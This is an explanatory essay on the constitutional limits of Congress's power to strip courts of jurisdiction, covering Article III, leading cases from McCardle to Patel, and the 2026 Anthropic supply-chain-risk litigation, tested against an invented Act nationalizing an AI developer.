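# Constitutional limits on Congress stripping federal court jurisdiction

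## What jurisdiction is, and a hypothetical Act to test

Jurisdiction is a court's legal power to hear and decide a kind of case. Congress decides much of what the federal courts may hear, and it has occasionally passed statutes that take away a court's power to hear a class of cases. Lawyers call this jurisdiction stripping. In 1868, Congress took away the Supreme Court's power to decide an appeal that the justices had already heard argued. In 2014, it closed the federal courts to every lawsuit about one piece of land in Michigan while one such lawsuit was under way.

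The exact limits of Congress's power over federal court jurisdiction are unsettled. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the first case in which the Supreme Court struck down an act of Congress, the Court held that judges have the power to "say what the law is". But the Constitution also lets Congress choose which classes of case reach the judges. *Congress's Power over Court Decisions* (2024), a Congressional Research Service overview for members of Congress, describes these principles as sometimes competing, and the Supreme Court has had to resolve the conflicts case by case.

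Scholars also disagree. Some think Congress can make almost any exception to what the Supreme Court hears on appeal. Others think it may not end the Court's role as final judge of important constitutional questions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Exceptions Clause and Congressional Control over Supreme Court Jurisdiction* (2024). Even the first group generally concedes that Congress must not use the power in a way that violates another part of the Constitution, such as the guarantee of due process. So a person whom Congress has shut out of court may do better or worse depending on which constitutional right is at stake.

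### The words of Article III

Article III, the part of the Constitution that creates the federal judicial power, is far shorter than the articles on Congress and the president, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Landmark Legislation* notes. Nearly all the arguments about jurisdiction stripping depend on a few phrases in Article III.

Section 1 gives the judicial power to "one supreme Court" and to "such inferior Courts as the Congress may from time to time ordain and establish". "Inferior" here means lower. The Supreme Court is therefore the only federal court the Constitution requires. The delegates of 1787 could not agree on whether to have any others, so they left the choice to Congress. Congress first created lower courts in the Judiciary Act of 1789, and there are now 94 district courts, which hold trials, and 13 courts of appeals above them. Their judges hold office "during good Behaviour",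 which in practice means for life, and Congress cannot cut their pay, so they can rule against Congress without risking their jobs or salaries.

Section 2 lists the kinds of case that federal courts may hear. Two matter most here: cases "arising under this Constitution", federal statutes or treaties, and "Controversies to which the United States shall be a Party". The list is an outer limit, and Congress has never given the federal courts jurisdiction over everything on it. For example, the list includes lawsuits between citizens of different States, but Congress lets the district courts hear them on that ground only if more than $75,000 is at stake. Article III would allow a federal court to hear an Ohioan's $50,000 contract claim against a Texan, but the statute does not. This is uncontroversial, since the Ohioan can sue in a state court.

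The same section then divides the Supreme Court's work in two. Cases under its original jurisdiction begin in the Supreme Court itself. These are cases that affect ambassadors and consuls or in which a State is a party, and they make up a small fraction of the Court's work. Congress can neither add to this jurisdiction, as *Marbury* established, nor subtract from it. The Court remarked in *California v. Arizona* (1979) that an attempt to withdraw it would raise "a grave constitutional question", according to the Congressional Research Service.

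Everything else comes to the Court under its appellate jurisdiction, the power to review what another court has decided. Article III grants this power "with such Exceptions, and under such Regulations as the Congress shall make". These words, known as the Exceptions Clause, make appellate jurisdiction the part of the Court's work that Congress can change. A company or an engineer who objects to a federal statute is neither a State nor an ambassador, so their case can reach the Supreme Court only on appeal, usually through a petition for certiorari, a request for review that the Court is free to refuse.

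State constitutions and state laws, rather than Congress, create the state courts. These courts handle most crimes, contracts, injuries and family disputes. They can also hear many types of claim under federal law (Lampe and Deal, *Federal and State Courts*, 2023). Their judges swear an oath to uphold the federal Constitution, and if they get federal law wrong, the losing side may ask the Supreme Court to review the decision (U.S. Courts, *Comparing Federal & State Courts*). However, state judges do not have the same protection as federal judges. Some face elections, and others serve fixed terms.

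A statute that bars a claim only from federal court leaves fifty state court systems free to hear it. To keep the claim out of every court, Congress would have to bar it from state courts too. Whether Congress may do that is a harder question than whether it may limit the courts it created.

### Four ways to lose a lawsuit

People who lose in court often say the judge "threw the case out". The phrase covers at least four events with different consequences.

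Suppose a Postal Service truck wrecks a parked car, and the car's owner sues the United States for the damage in the nearest state court. Congress has given negligence suits against the United States to the federal district courts alone, so the state court has no jurisdiction, even if the driver was clearly at fault. The two sides cannot give the court jurisdiction by agreeing to stay there, and the judge has to raise the problem even if neither side mentions it. Dismissing the case for lack of jurisdiction does not decide who was at fault, so the owner can file again in federal district court.

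Now the owner is in the right court but relies only on a federal rule about truck inspections, one that an agency enforces and private people may not. The court has jurisdiction. What the owner lacks is a right to sue, which lawyers call a cause of action: some rule of law that lets this person go to court over this wrong. In *Bell v. Hood* (1946) a group of people sought damages from FBI agents over searches and arrests that they said were unconstitutional. The trial judge dismissed the suit for want of jurisdiction, and the Supreme Court held that this was the wrong order of business. The judge had to accept jurisdiction first, and only then decide whether the Constitution gave the plaintiffs a right to damages. (Standing, the requirement that a plaintiff has suffered a real injury, is a separate matter, which courts do class with jurisdiction. A company that has lost all its property would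 have no trouble with it.)

Sovereign immunity is the doctrine that the United States can be sued only if Congress consents. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress consented to suits over negligent driving but not over lost mail. If a mail truck hits a car, the car's owner can therefore sue, but the owner of a parcel lost in the crash cannot. Courts usually treat the lack of consent as a defect of jurisdiction, which is the main reason people confuse immunity with jurisdiction. But immunity depends on who the defendant is, so the same judge could hear the same complaint about the parcel against a private courier. Immunity also protects the United States in every court. In *California v. Arizona*, the Supreme Court accepted that if Congress refused consent in all courts, the refusal would bind the Supreme Court too, even in its original jurisdiction.

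Last, the owner may lose on the merits. The judge has jurisdiction, the owner has a right to sue, and the United States has consented, but the evidence shows that the car was standing in the middle of the road. Once the judgment is final, the owner cannot take the same claim to another court.

Congress has a tool for each of these. It can close a court, abolish a right to sue that it created, withdraw its consent, or change the law of negligence so that the owner loses. It cannot use the last tool against a constitutional claim, because a statute cannot repeal the Fifth Amendment. At most, Congress can try to prevent every judge from applying the amendment.

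### The hypothetical Act

Government ownership and control of AI companies became an open proposal in 2026. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would move half the stock of certain AI companies into a public fund, and President Trump talked of a federal "partnership" with such companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By October, Trump had ruled out nationalizing the leading labs but said he "might" take stakes in them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). At the end of that month, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for full nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), and a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), ruled out any rescue for the owners. Control is also in dispute. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven,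 2026) describes how the government labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to change its product for the Pentagon. Anthropic took the dispute to court.

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge the Sanders bill's constitutionality if it becomes law. Suppose a future Congress wanted to take more than half the stock and prevent courts from hearing any such challenge. It might write an Act like the one below, which is invented and deliberately extreme so that each clause tests a limit that ordinary statutes do not come near.

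1. The model weights, the computers and all the shares of one AI developer, which the Act names, become the property of the United States. (Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and they are the main asset a government would want.)
2. The company and its staff must obey the orders of a federal Director. Anyone who disobeys faces fines and prosecution.
3. The Director may hold named engineers at a secure site.
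4. A board fixes the compensation for everything the United States takes. Nobody may appeal from its decision.
5. No court, federal or state, may hear any claim about the Act, including a claim that the Act violates the Constitution. Courts must dismiss any such case that is already pending.
6. The United States withdraws all consent to suit over anything done under the Act.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes all such plans, distinguishes "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, from "soft" kinds such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. Clause 1 is hard nationalization. Clauses 2 and 3 also give the government control over people, which it would need if the weights were of little use without the engineers who understand them.

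The company could still file a complaint in a district court. The government would ask the judge to dismiss it under clause 5, and the judge would have to decide whether clause 5 applies and whether it is valid. Courts have long held that they always have the power to determine their own jurisdiction, and Congress has no obvious way to stop a judge from reading a statute that limits the court's jurisdiction. The judge could also reject part of the Act and keep the rest. If the judge rejected clause 5, the company would get a hearing but might still lose on every other point.

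Most of the doctrines bear on clause 5. Under the clear-statement rule, judges do not read a statute to bar constitutional claims unless it plainly says so. Many laws that look like complete bars therefore still allow constitutional claims. Others only channel challenges, sending them all to one named court or procedure and closing the rest. Clause 5 mentions constitutional claims by name and leaves no court open, so it tests what happens when judges cannot avoid the constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly.

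The result may then differ from court to court. Clause 5 depends on the Exceptions Clause when applied to the Supreme Court, and on Congress's choice whether to have lower federal courts when applied to the district courts and courts of appeals. Applying it to the state courts requires a third justification. The Act presents the hardest case, in which all of these courts lose jurisdiction at once.

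The second sentence of clause 5, which orders courts to dismiss pending cases, tests how much of *United States v. Klein* (1872) survives. In that case the Supreme Court refused to obey a statute framed as a limit on jurisdiction, because Congress had used it to dictate a rule of decision, a legal standard that determines who wins a case. Clause 1 raises another problem because it names a single company. The Court has been fairly tolerant of narrow laws, and in *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016) it upheld one that Congress had written for a single numbered lawsuit over the assets of Iran's central bank. But the Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, laws by which a legislature punishes a named person without trial, and a company that loses everything under a statute that names it will argue that the statute is a bill of attainder.

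The relevant remedy for the engineers in clause 3 is habeas corpus, a court proceeding in which the government must justify detaining someone. The Constitution's Suspension Clause specifically protects habeas by allowing the government to suspend it only in rebellion or invasion, when public safety requires it. The Act contains no finding that either has occurred, so the engineers have an argument that their employer lacks.

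The company's strongest textual support is the Takings Clause, the Fifth Amendment rule that the government may take private property for public use only with just compensation. Clause 4 tests who decides what compensation is just. Clause 6 tests whether the owners can collect it, because owners seeking payment normally rely on the Tucker Act, the statute by which the United States consents to money claims, including takings claims, in the Court of Federal Claims. With that consent gone, the owners would have to show that the Constitution itself requires some court to hear them. They might also try to avoid suing the United States by bringing an officer suit, which names an official personally, here most obviously the Director, to stop or undo an unlawful act.

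Clause 2 differs from the others in practice because the United States cannot convict anyone of a crime without a judge, though it can take over a data center without one. If an engineer disobeys the Director, the government has to go to court, and the engineer will argue that the order was unconstitutional. Clause 5 forbids courts to hear any "claim" about the Act. A drafter could easily overlook whether a defense counts as a claim, but a judge asked to send the engineer to prison would have to decide.

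## How courts read a law that bars review

A judge who receives the government's motion to dismiss under clause 5 will start with the words of the clause and consider only later, if at all, whether Congress had the power to enact it. American judges avoid ruling on the validity of a statute when they can decide the case some other way. If a statute has two plausible readings and one of them might violate the Constitution, they normally choose the other. This practice, called constitutional avoidance, has allowed many lawsuits to proceed that Congress appeared to have forbidden.

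### Delaying, channeling and barring review

Since 1867, federal tax law has forbidden suits to stop the collection of a tax "in any court by any person". Despite this broad wording, the law only delays review. A taxpayer who thinks a tax is unconstitutional can pay it, ask the Internal Revenue Service for a refund, and sue if the agency refuses.

Other laws channel review to a particular court. Michael Elgin lost his federal job because he had never registered for the draft. He and others in the same position sued in federal district court, arguing that it was unconstitutional to require only men to register. But Congress had directed federal employees who lose their jobs to appeal to an administrative board, and from there to one specialized court of appeals. In *Elgin v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Supreme Court held that Elgin had to follow that process even for a constitutional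 claim. The majority considered it sufficient that the court of appeals could strike down a statute, even though the board believed that it could not do so itself.

Laws that bar all court review, at every stage, are much rarer than the wording of statutes suggests, and judges often have to decide whether a statute does so. The Medicare statute, for example, forbids certain suits against the government on "any claim arising under" the program. In *Shalala v. Illinois Council on Long Term Care* (2000), an association of nursing homes wanted to challenge new Medicare rules in court immediately. The Court held, five to four, that the homes had to go through the agency before they could go to court. The majority added that it would not apply the provision where doing so would mean no review at all.

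Delaying review can do as much damage as barring it. A refund with interest leaves a taxpayer roughly where they started, but an AI developer cannot recover the secrecy of model weights that the government has already copied and shared. The Court took this kind of harm into account in *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023). Federal law lets companies appeal the Federal Trade Commission's final orders to a court of appeals, but Axon, which makes Tasers, argued that the commission's whole in-house procedure was unconstitutional. The Court let Axon go to a district court at once, because a later appeal could not undo the harm of having gone through an unlawful proceeding. The company in the hypothetical Act would make a similar argument against any procedure that let it sue only after the seizure.

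### The presumption of review

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how federal agencies act, usually gives people wronged by an agency a right to judicial review. One exception is where "statutes preclude judicial review". Litigants therefore often argue over whether another statute precludes review, and the Supreme Court starts by assuming that it does not.

The usual authority is *Bowen v. Michigan Academy of Family Physicians* (1986). A Medicare regulation allowed different payments to different groups of family doctors for similar work, and the doctors who received less sued. They won in the lower courts. In the Supreme Court, the government argued only that no court should have heard the case, and it had decent support in the statute's text. Congress had provided for court appeals over hospital benefits, but for doctors' bills only a hearing before the private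 insurer that processed the claim. The government also relied on the sentence about claims "arising under" Medicare.

Every justice who took part rejected the argument that the law barred the doctors' suit. Justice Stevens wrote that the Court starts from a "strong presumption that Congress intends judicial review of administrative action". Congress had left disputes about the amount of a particular bill, many of them over small sums, to the insurers. The doctors were challenging the rule insurers used to calculate the bills, and the courts could hear that challenge because Congress had not clearly barred it.

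The presumption in favor of judicial review covers claims that an agency broke a statute as well as constitutional claims. Because it is a presumption about what Congress intended, Congress can defeat it with specific words or with a statutory scheme from which judges can fairly infer that Congress wanted no review.

### A clear statement for constitutional claims

Judges require clearer language from Congress to bar constitutional claims than to bar other claims. This clear-statement rule comes mainly from two cases in which courts heard the plaintiffs' claims but eventually ruled against them.

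William Robison, a conscientious objector, did two years of civilian work in place of military service. The Veterans' Administration refused him the education benefits it paid to veterans, and he argued that the exclusion violated the First and Fifth Amendments. The statute governing the agency appeared to bar his suit. It made the agency's decisions on "any question of law or fact" under the benefits laws "final and conclusive" and denied "any court of the United States" the power to review them.

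In *Johnson v. Robison* (1974), the Supreme Court held that these words did not bar Robison's suit because he was challenging Congress's decision to exclude conscientious objectors from benefits. The agency had applied the benefits law correctly, and Robison was not asking a court to review an agency decision "under" that law. The justices also considered the bar's purpose. Congress had wanted to spare the courts and the agency a large number of small benefits cases, and to keep technical decisions uniform. A challenge to the law itself threatened neither aim, and the agency had said that it could not decide such challenges. The Court then considered Robison's claims and rejected them.

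*Webster v. Doe* (1988) involved a different sort of statute, one that did not mention courts. The National Security Act of 1947 let the Director of Central Intelligence dismiss any employee whenever he deemed it "necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States". Doe, a CIA electronics technician who worked under cover, told the agency that he was gay, and the Director dismissed him. The government relied on another exception in the Administrative Procedure Act, for decisions that the law commits to an agency's discretion.

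The Court held that Doe could not argue that the Director had misused the 1947 Act, because the Act allowed any dismissal the Director deemed "advisable" and gave judges no standard for testing that judgment. But Doe could argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that if Congress means to preclude review of constitutional claims, "its intent to do so must be clear". He added that a statute would raise a "serious constitutional question" if it barred every court from hearing a colorable constitutional claim, meaning one substantial enough to deserve serious argument. Justice Scalia, dissenting, did not find the question so serious. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected Doe's constitutional claims in 1993.

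The rule's obvious weakness is that it departs from the plain wording of the law. An ordinary reader who saw "any court" and "any question of law" in the veterans' statute would not guess that it allowed Robison's suit. A defender of the government could fairly complain that the judges were misreading clear text to protect their own power. The better defense of the rule is more about politics than language. A legislator can vote to make decisions "final and conclusive" without noticing that this might stop anyone from enforcing the First Amendment. If the law has to mention the Constitution, opponents and reporters will notice, and the people who voted for it will have to explain themselves. Drafters have also known about the rule for half a century. Congress would need only a few more words to state that a law bars constitutional claims, so when it leaves them out, that is some evidence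 that it did not intend to bar those claims.

The rule applies only where a statute would leave no court to hear the claim. The majority in *Elgin* refused to apply it because the claim in that case could still reach a court. If Congress merely sends a constitutional claim to a particular court, judges need only find that intention "fairly discernible" in the statute, which is a much easier test for the government to pass.

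### A bar that the Court enforced

The Court does sometimes apply a broad bar as written. Pankajkumar Patel, who had entered the United States illegally in the 1990s, applied to become a lawful permanent resident. While the application was pending, he ticked a box on a Georgia driver's license form stating that he was a US citizen. Patel said this was a mistake, but an immigration judge decided that he had lied, which made him ineligible for permanent residence and exposed him to deportation.

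The immigration statute provides that "no court shall have jurisdiction to review any judgment regarding the granting of relief" of this kind. In *Patel v. Garland* (2022), Patel argued that "judgment" meant a decision that calls for discretion, such as whether he deserved to stay, and that a court could still correct a plain mistake about what he had been thinking when he ticked a box. The government also argued for a narrower reading than the lower court's, so the Supreme Court appointed an outside lawyer to defend the lower court's reading. The Court adopted that broader reading by five votes to four. Justice Barrett's majority opinion held that "any judgment" included findings of fact, and that the text was too clear for the presumption of review to change the result. Justice Gorsuch wrote in dissent that the ruling left courts powerless to correct even an obvious factual error with terrible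 consequences.

*Patel* makes it risky to assume that judges will always find a narrow reading. However, the same statute preserves review of "constitutional claims or questions of law", and the majority relied on that provision, reasoning that Congress had listed what the courts could still hear and had not included questions of fact. The case is therefore good evidence that the Court will enforce a bar on reviewing facts, but weak evidence of how it would treat a law that tries to bar constitutional claims, which Congress had expressly allowed here.

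### Anthropic's two lawsuits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how much can depend on the review provisions of two similar statutes. On March 3, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that the company was a supply chain risk. He relied on section 3252 of title 10, a 2010 law that covers only defense procurement, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers federal agencies generally. Anthropic received notice the next day and on March 9 filed two cases on opposite sides of the country.

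Anthropic had little choice about filing the case in Washington. The 2018 Act gives a supplier 60 days after notice of an exclusion to petition the D.C. Circuit, and another subsection bars all other judicial review of any "action taken under" the exclusion power. A supplier that misses the deadline, or files in its local district court, can therefore lose without any judge considering whether the exclusion was lawful. Anthropic took care to state in its petition that the filing was timely and that the court had jurisdiction. It alleged First and Fifth Amendment violations alongside its statutory claims, and the review provision lists constitutional violations among the grounds for setting an exclusion aside.

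In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The court heard argument in May and rejected the company's challenge by two votes to one on September 25 (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

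The majority described the review provision as one that "channels" judicial review to the D.C. Circuit, and it went on to decide both constitutional claims. It held that the Department had satisfied due process by notifying the company promptly and then giving it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. On the First Amendment, it found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and not because the company favored more regulation of AI. Judge Henderson's dissent was about something else. As CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains, Henderson read the 2018 Act as aimed at deceptive and intentionally subversive acts, which would exclude open insistence on contract terms. (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.)

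So a court still ruled fully on the constitutional questions, even though the statute bars "other" review. The clear-statement rule was unnecessary because Congress had left open one court that could hear every claim. The wording may leave a gap. A supplier who thought the 2018 Act itself unconstitutional might file in a district court and argue, as Robison did, that it was challenging Congress and not an action "under" the Act. After *Elgin* this argument would probably fail, because the D.C. Circuit can hear the same claim.

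The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reached the opposite result on August 27, ruling for Anthropic on nearly every claim in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also found that it should have given notice and a chance to respond before acting, because the record contained no evidence of an emergency. The order also limited what the 2010 law allows. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 Act refers to "any person", which made the government's statutory argument easier in Washington. But the two courts also disagreed about how the Constitution applied to largely the same events.

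The 2010 law has its own limit on review. Under Section 3252, if the Secretary uses the power to limit disclosure of information about an exclusion, nobody may obtain review "in a bid protest" before the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, "or in any Federal court". A bid protest is a complaint that the government broke the rules in awarding a contract. The last five words could be read with "bid protest", so that the sentence forbids only bid protests in either place, or on their own, so that it forbids every kind of suit in every federal court. The presumption of review favors the narrower reading. The sentence does not mention constitutional claims, so *Webster* makes the wider reading very hard to defend against one.

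Judge Lin's order has no section on jurisdiction. The government cited the power to limit disclosure for another purpose, to show that the company had received all the process it was due. Judge Lin answered that obeying a statute does not excuse the government from its constitutional duties. Judge Lin also said that no concern about secrecy could explain the lack of notice, because the government had filed its whole administrative record on the public docket. The *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* had taken the same view in March. The public filing also suggests that the condition for the limit on review was never met.

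Channeling had a practical effect well before either court finished its case. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that, hours after the March injunction, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator with the company, posted that the designation was still "in full force and effect". The California court could stop the government from using the 2010 law, but only the D.C. Circuit could review the exclusion under the 2018 Act, and that court declined to suspend the exclusion.

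Neither dispute is over. The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit, rather than the three-judge panel, to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has a judgment against its designation under one law but remains subject to exclusion under the other.

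The America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the government in Washington, but it still supported judicial review. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer criticized much of the California decision but agreed with Judge Lin that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

### Channeling and permitting laws

Congress channeled review more tightly in the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. Challengers could file only in the D.C. Circuit, whether they contested "this Act" itself or actions under it, so Robison's argument was unavailable to them. They had 165 days from enactment to challenge the law itself.

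TikTok sued in under two weeks, arguing among other things that the law violated the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case on an accelerated schedule and unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, less than nine months after Congress passed it. Nobody seriously suggested that sending the case to one court was a way of denying review. If Congress wanted to nationalize an AI company and feared years of litigation in scattered district courts, a clause like this would be far safer than clause 5. The government would get a quick and probably final ruling, though it might lose.

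Congress can also reduce litigation without limiting any court's jurisdiction. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33 on November 19, 2026. Huntington (2026), in *Affordability and jobs act passes Senate*, reports that the bill would remove the government's duty to consult tribes about certain projects under the National Historic Preservation Act. Without that duty, no one could claim that an agency had failed to perform it. Senator Alex Padilla objected that sacred places could be destroyed "without adequate legal recourse". The House had not voted as of December 1, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform bill* (2026).

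Congress can stop a constitutional claim only by limiting the courts' jurisdiction, because repealing a statutory duty does not affect the claim. In 2023, Congress limited the courts' jurisdiction over most challenges to the permits of a single gas pipeline, the Mountain Valley Pipeline.

### Reading clause 5

Clause 4 of the hypothetical Act, taken alone, would be easy for a judge to interpret. It bars appeals from the board's decision on compensation. As in *Michigan Academy*, a judge could apply that bar to a dispute over the amount of one payment and still hear a challenge to the method the board uses to calculate all payments. As in *Webster*, the judge could also note that the clause does not mention the Constitution and let the owners argue that they had not received just compensation.

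Clause 5 prevents a court from taking either approach. It covers "any claim about the Act", so the company cannot use *Robison*'s distinction between challenging an agency's decision and challenging the law. It applies to both federal and state courts and provides for no later review, so a judge could not say that Congress had channeled the case to another court or a later stage. Above all, it covers claims that the Act violates the Constitution, which is the clear statement the Court looked for in *Webster* and did not find.

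A determined judge could still allow some borderline claims. If the Director seized the computers of a second company, which the Act does not name, that company could argue that the Director acted without authority under the Act. Judges have often read bars on review to allow such claims. The engineers held under clause 3 have a better argument, because clause 5 does not mention habeas corpus, and in *INS v. St. Cyr* (2001) the Court refused to read general words about judicial review as repealing it.

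None of this helps the named company with its main claim, that Congress had no right to take its weights and shares on these terms. Constitutional avoidance requires a second plausible reading. In *Jennings v. Rodriguez* (2018), the Supreme Court reversed judges who had used avoidance to add time limits and regular bail hearings to immigration detention laws, and it told courts to interpret statutes, not rewrite them. Clause 5 expressly covers "a claim that the Act violates the Constitution," so a judge who read it to exclude such claims would be rewriting it. The judge would instead have to decide whether Congress can forbid every court to hear the company, a question the Court avoided in *Webster* by reading the statute narrowly.

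## Congress's power over appeals to the Supreme Court

Because of the Exceptions Clause, the Constitution's text supports Congress more clearly on the Supreme Court than on any other court that clause 5 closes. Congress also has a precedent in *Ex parte McCardle* (1869), in which the justices dismissed a case they had already heard argued, because Congress had repealed the law that let them hear it.

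### Ex parte McCardle

After the Civil War, Congress put ten southern States under military rule through the Military Reconstruction Act of 1867. President Andrew Johnson vetoed the Act as unconstitutional, but Congress overrode the veto. Opponents of the Act had some reason to hope the Supreme Court would help them, because it had held in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866) that the army could not try civilians in Indiana while the ordinary courts there were open. Mississippi and Georgia sued directly in the Supreme Court to stop the Act. The Court dismissed both suits as political, but Justice Nelson suggested that it might decide the constitutional questions "in a proper case with proper parties".

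William McCardle, a newspaper editor in Mississippi, wrote that the officers in charge of Reconstruction should have "their heads shaved, their ears cropped, their foreheads branded". On November 8, 1867, the army arrested him for libel, inciting insurrection and other offenses, and the local commander ordered a trial before a military commission. McCardle asked the federal circuit court for habeas corpus. Judge Robert Hill turned him down, reasoning that Congress had expressly authorized military rule in Mississippi but not in Indiana. According to the statement of facts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ex parte McCardle*, Hill's court then released him on bail while he appealed.

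McCardle could appeal only because of another Reconstruction law, the Habeas Corpus Act of 1867. Congress had passed it to protect freed slaves from hostile state courts. It let federal judges release anyone held in violation of the Constitution, and it gave the losing side an appeal to the Supreme Court. President Johnson's attorney general declined to defend the Reconstruction Act, so Senator Lyman Trumbull, who had helped pass the 1867 law, represented the government. Trumbull argued that the 1867 law did not cover McCardle's appeal. The justices unanimously disagreed in February 1868. They heard the case itself over four days in March, beginning a week after the House impeached Johnson.

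Republicans in Congress feared that they would lose the case. The House had already passed a bill to require a two-thirds vote of the justices before the Court could strike down a statute, and another proposal would have ended the Court's appellate jurisdiction over every case arising from the Reconstruction Acts. Both stalled. House Republicans then added a section to a minor bill about tax appeals that repealed the right of appeal under the 1867 Act, even for appeals already filed. The bill passed with little debate, and Democrats were furious when they realized what it did. Representative Robert Schenck replied that he considered it his duty "to clip the wings of that court".

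Johnson vetoed the bill during his own impeachment trial, warning that such a precedent might "sweep away every check on arbitrary and unconstitutional legislation". Congress overrode the veto 33 to 9 in the Senate and 115 to 57 in the House, according to a 1955 essay by Justice Harold Burton reprinted in the Federal Judicial Center's *Ex parte McCardle* (2020). The repeal became law on March 27, 1868, eighteen days after the argument ended.

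The Court put the case off for a year, partly because Chief Justice Salmon Chase had to preside over the impeachment trial. When the lawyers returned in March 1869, McCardle's side argued that the Court's appellate jurisdiction came from the Constitution, not from Congress, and that Congress could not take away jurisdiction over a pending case. Chase agreed that the jurisdiction came from the Constitution, but the Constitution lets Congress make exceptions to it, and he could hardly imagine a plainer exception than this repeal. He added that the justices were "not at liberty to inquire into the motives of the legislature". A court without jurisdiction can only announce that fact and dismiss the case, and all eight justices agreed to dismiss McCardle's on April 12, 1869.

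### The route that Congress left open

The short final paragraph of Chase's opinion has caused much of the later argument. McCardle's lawyers had assumed that the repeal ended all of the Court's appellate power over habeas cases. Chase called this "an error" because the repeal affected only appeals under the 1867 Act and left in place any power the Court had exercised before then.

Chase was referring to the Judiciary Act of 1789, which let a prisoner ask the Supreme Court for a writ of habeas corpus. Lawyers call this an "original" petition because the prisoner files it directly with the justices, but it falls under the Court's appellate jurisdiction because the justices are reviewing another court's decision to leave the prisoner in custody. The procedure was clumsier than an appeal, but prisoners could use it to raise the same questions.

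Within months of McCardle's case, another Mississippi civilian, named Yerger, asked the Supreme Court to review his detention. The army was holding him for trial by military commission for murder, and the circuit court had refused to release him. In *Ex parte Yerger* (1869), the attorney general argued that Congress had meant to end the Court's whole appellate power in such cases, not merely to replace a simple remedy with a "cumbrous and inconvenient" one. He was surely right about what the House Republicans wanted, since they would not have cared which form of proceeding McCardle's lawyers used.

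Chase rejected the argument in October 1869. The repeal mentioned only the 1867 Act, and the Supreme Court would not infer that Congress had also repealed the 1789 Act, particularly when a prisoner might otherwise be "wholly without remedy". Chase added that a law like the 1868 repeal was "hardly to be justified except upon some imperious public exigency", but he accepted that Congress could decide whether such an emergency existed. The Court never ruled on the military commissions. Congress restored the right of appeal in 1885, according to the Federal Judicial Center's shorter summary of McCardle's case.

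The Supreme Court used the same reasoning to uphold limits in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. Under the Act, a state prisoner who has already lost one federal habeas case needs a court of appeals' permission to file another, and neither side can seek Supreme Court review of that court's decision by appeal or certiorari. Ellis Wayne Felker was awaiting execution in Georgia for murder when the Act became law on April 24. He asked the court of appeals for permission on May 2, and it refused the same day. The next day, the Supreme Court halted the execution and agreed to consider whether the Act unconstitutionally restricted its jurisdiction.

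The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously decided *Felker v. Turpin* (1996) eight weeks later. Chief Justice Rehnquist noted that the Act did not mention original habeas petitions in the Supreme Court. Relying on *Yerger*, he declined to find that Congress had abolished them by implication. Because Felker could still file such a petition, he had no claim under the Exceptions Clause. The Court then denied his petition because its rules reserve this remedy for "exceptional circumstances". Georgia executed him less than five months later.

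In both cases the Court avoided the constitutional question by finding a route to review that Congress had not mentioned. Congress could prevent this by listing every route. Justice Souter, joined by two colleagues, wrote separately in *Felker* that if the other routes turned out to be closed, whether Congress had exceeded its power would be an open question. The route in both cases was habeas corpus, which is for people in custody. An AI developer that has lost its model weights is not in custody, so neither case offers it another way to reach the justices.

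### Rival readings of the Exceptions Clause

Many scholars, notably Herbert Wechsler and Gerald Gunther, read the clause as giving Congress plenary power, meaning that nothing in Article III itself limits the exceptions Congress may make. They start from the text, which mentions exceptions and regulations "as the Congress shall make" and sets no limit on either. They can also point to the First Congress, which gave the Supreme Court no power to review federal criminal trials and let it review state courts only in some federal cases.

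Wechsler also argued that judges rule on constitutional questions because they have to decide the case before them, not because the Constitution gives them a special job of policing the rest of the government. On this view, if Congress validly takes the case away from them, they no longer have a duty to answer the question.

Even on this reading, Congress must obey the rest of the Constitution. It could not, for example, allow appeals only by white litigants. Scholars call such limits external because they come from outside Article III. A few doubt that external limits bind Congress here, but Epps and Trammell (2023), in *The False Promise of Jurisdiction Stripping*, reject this view as unpopular and implausible. That view would let Congress pass any unconstitutional law and forbid the courts to rule against it.

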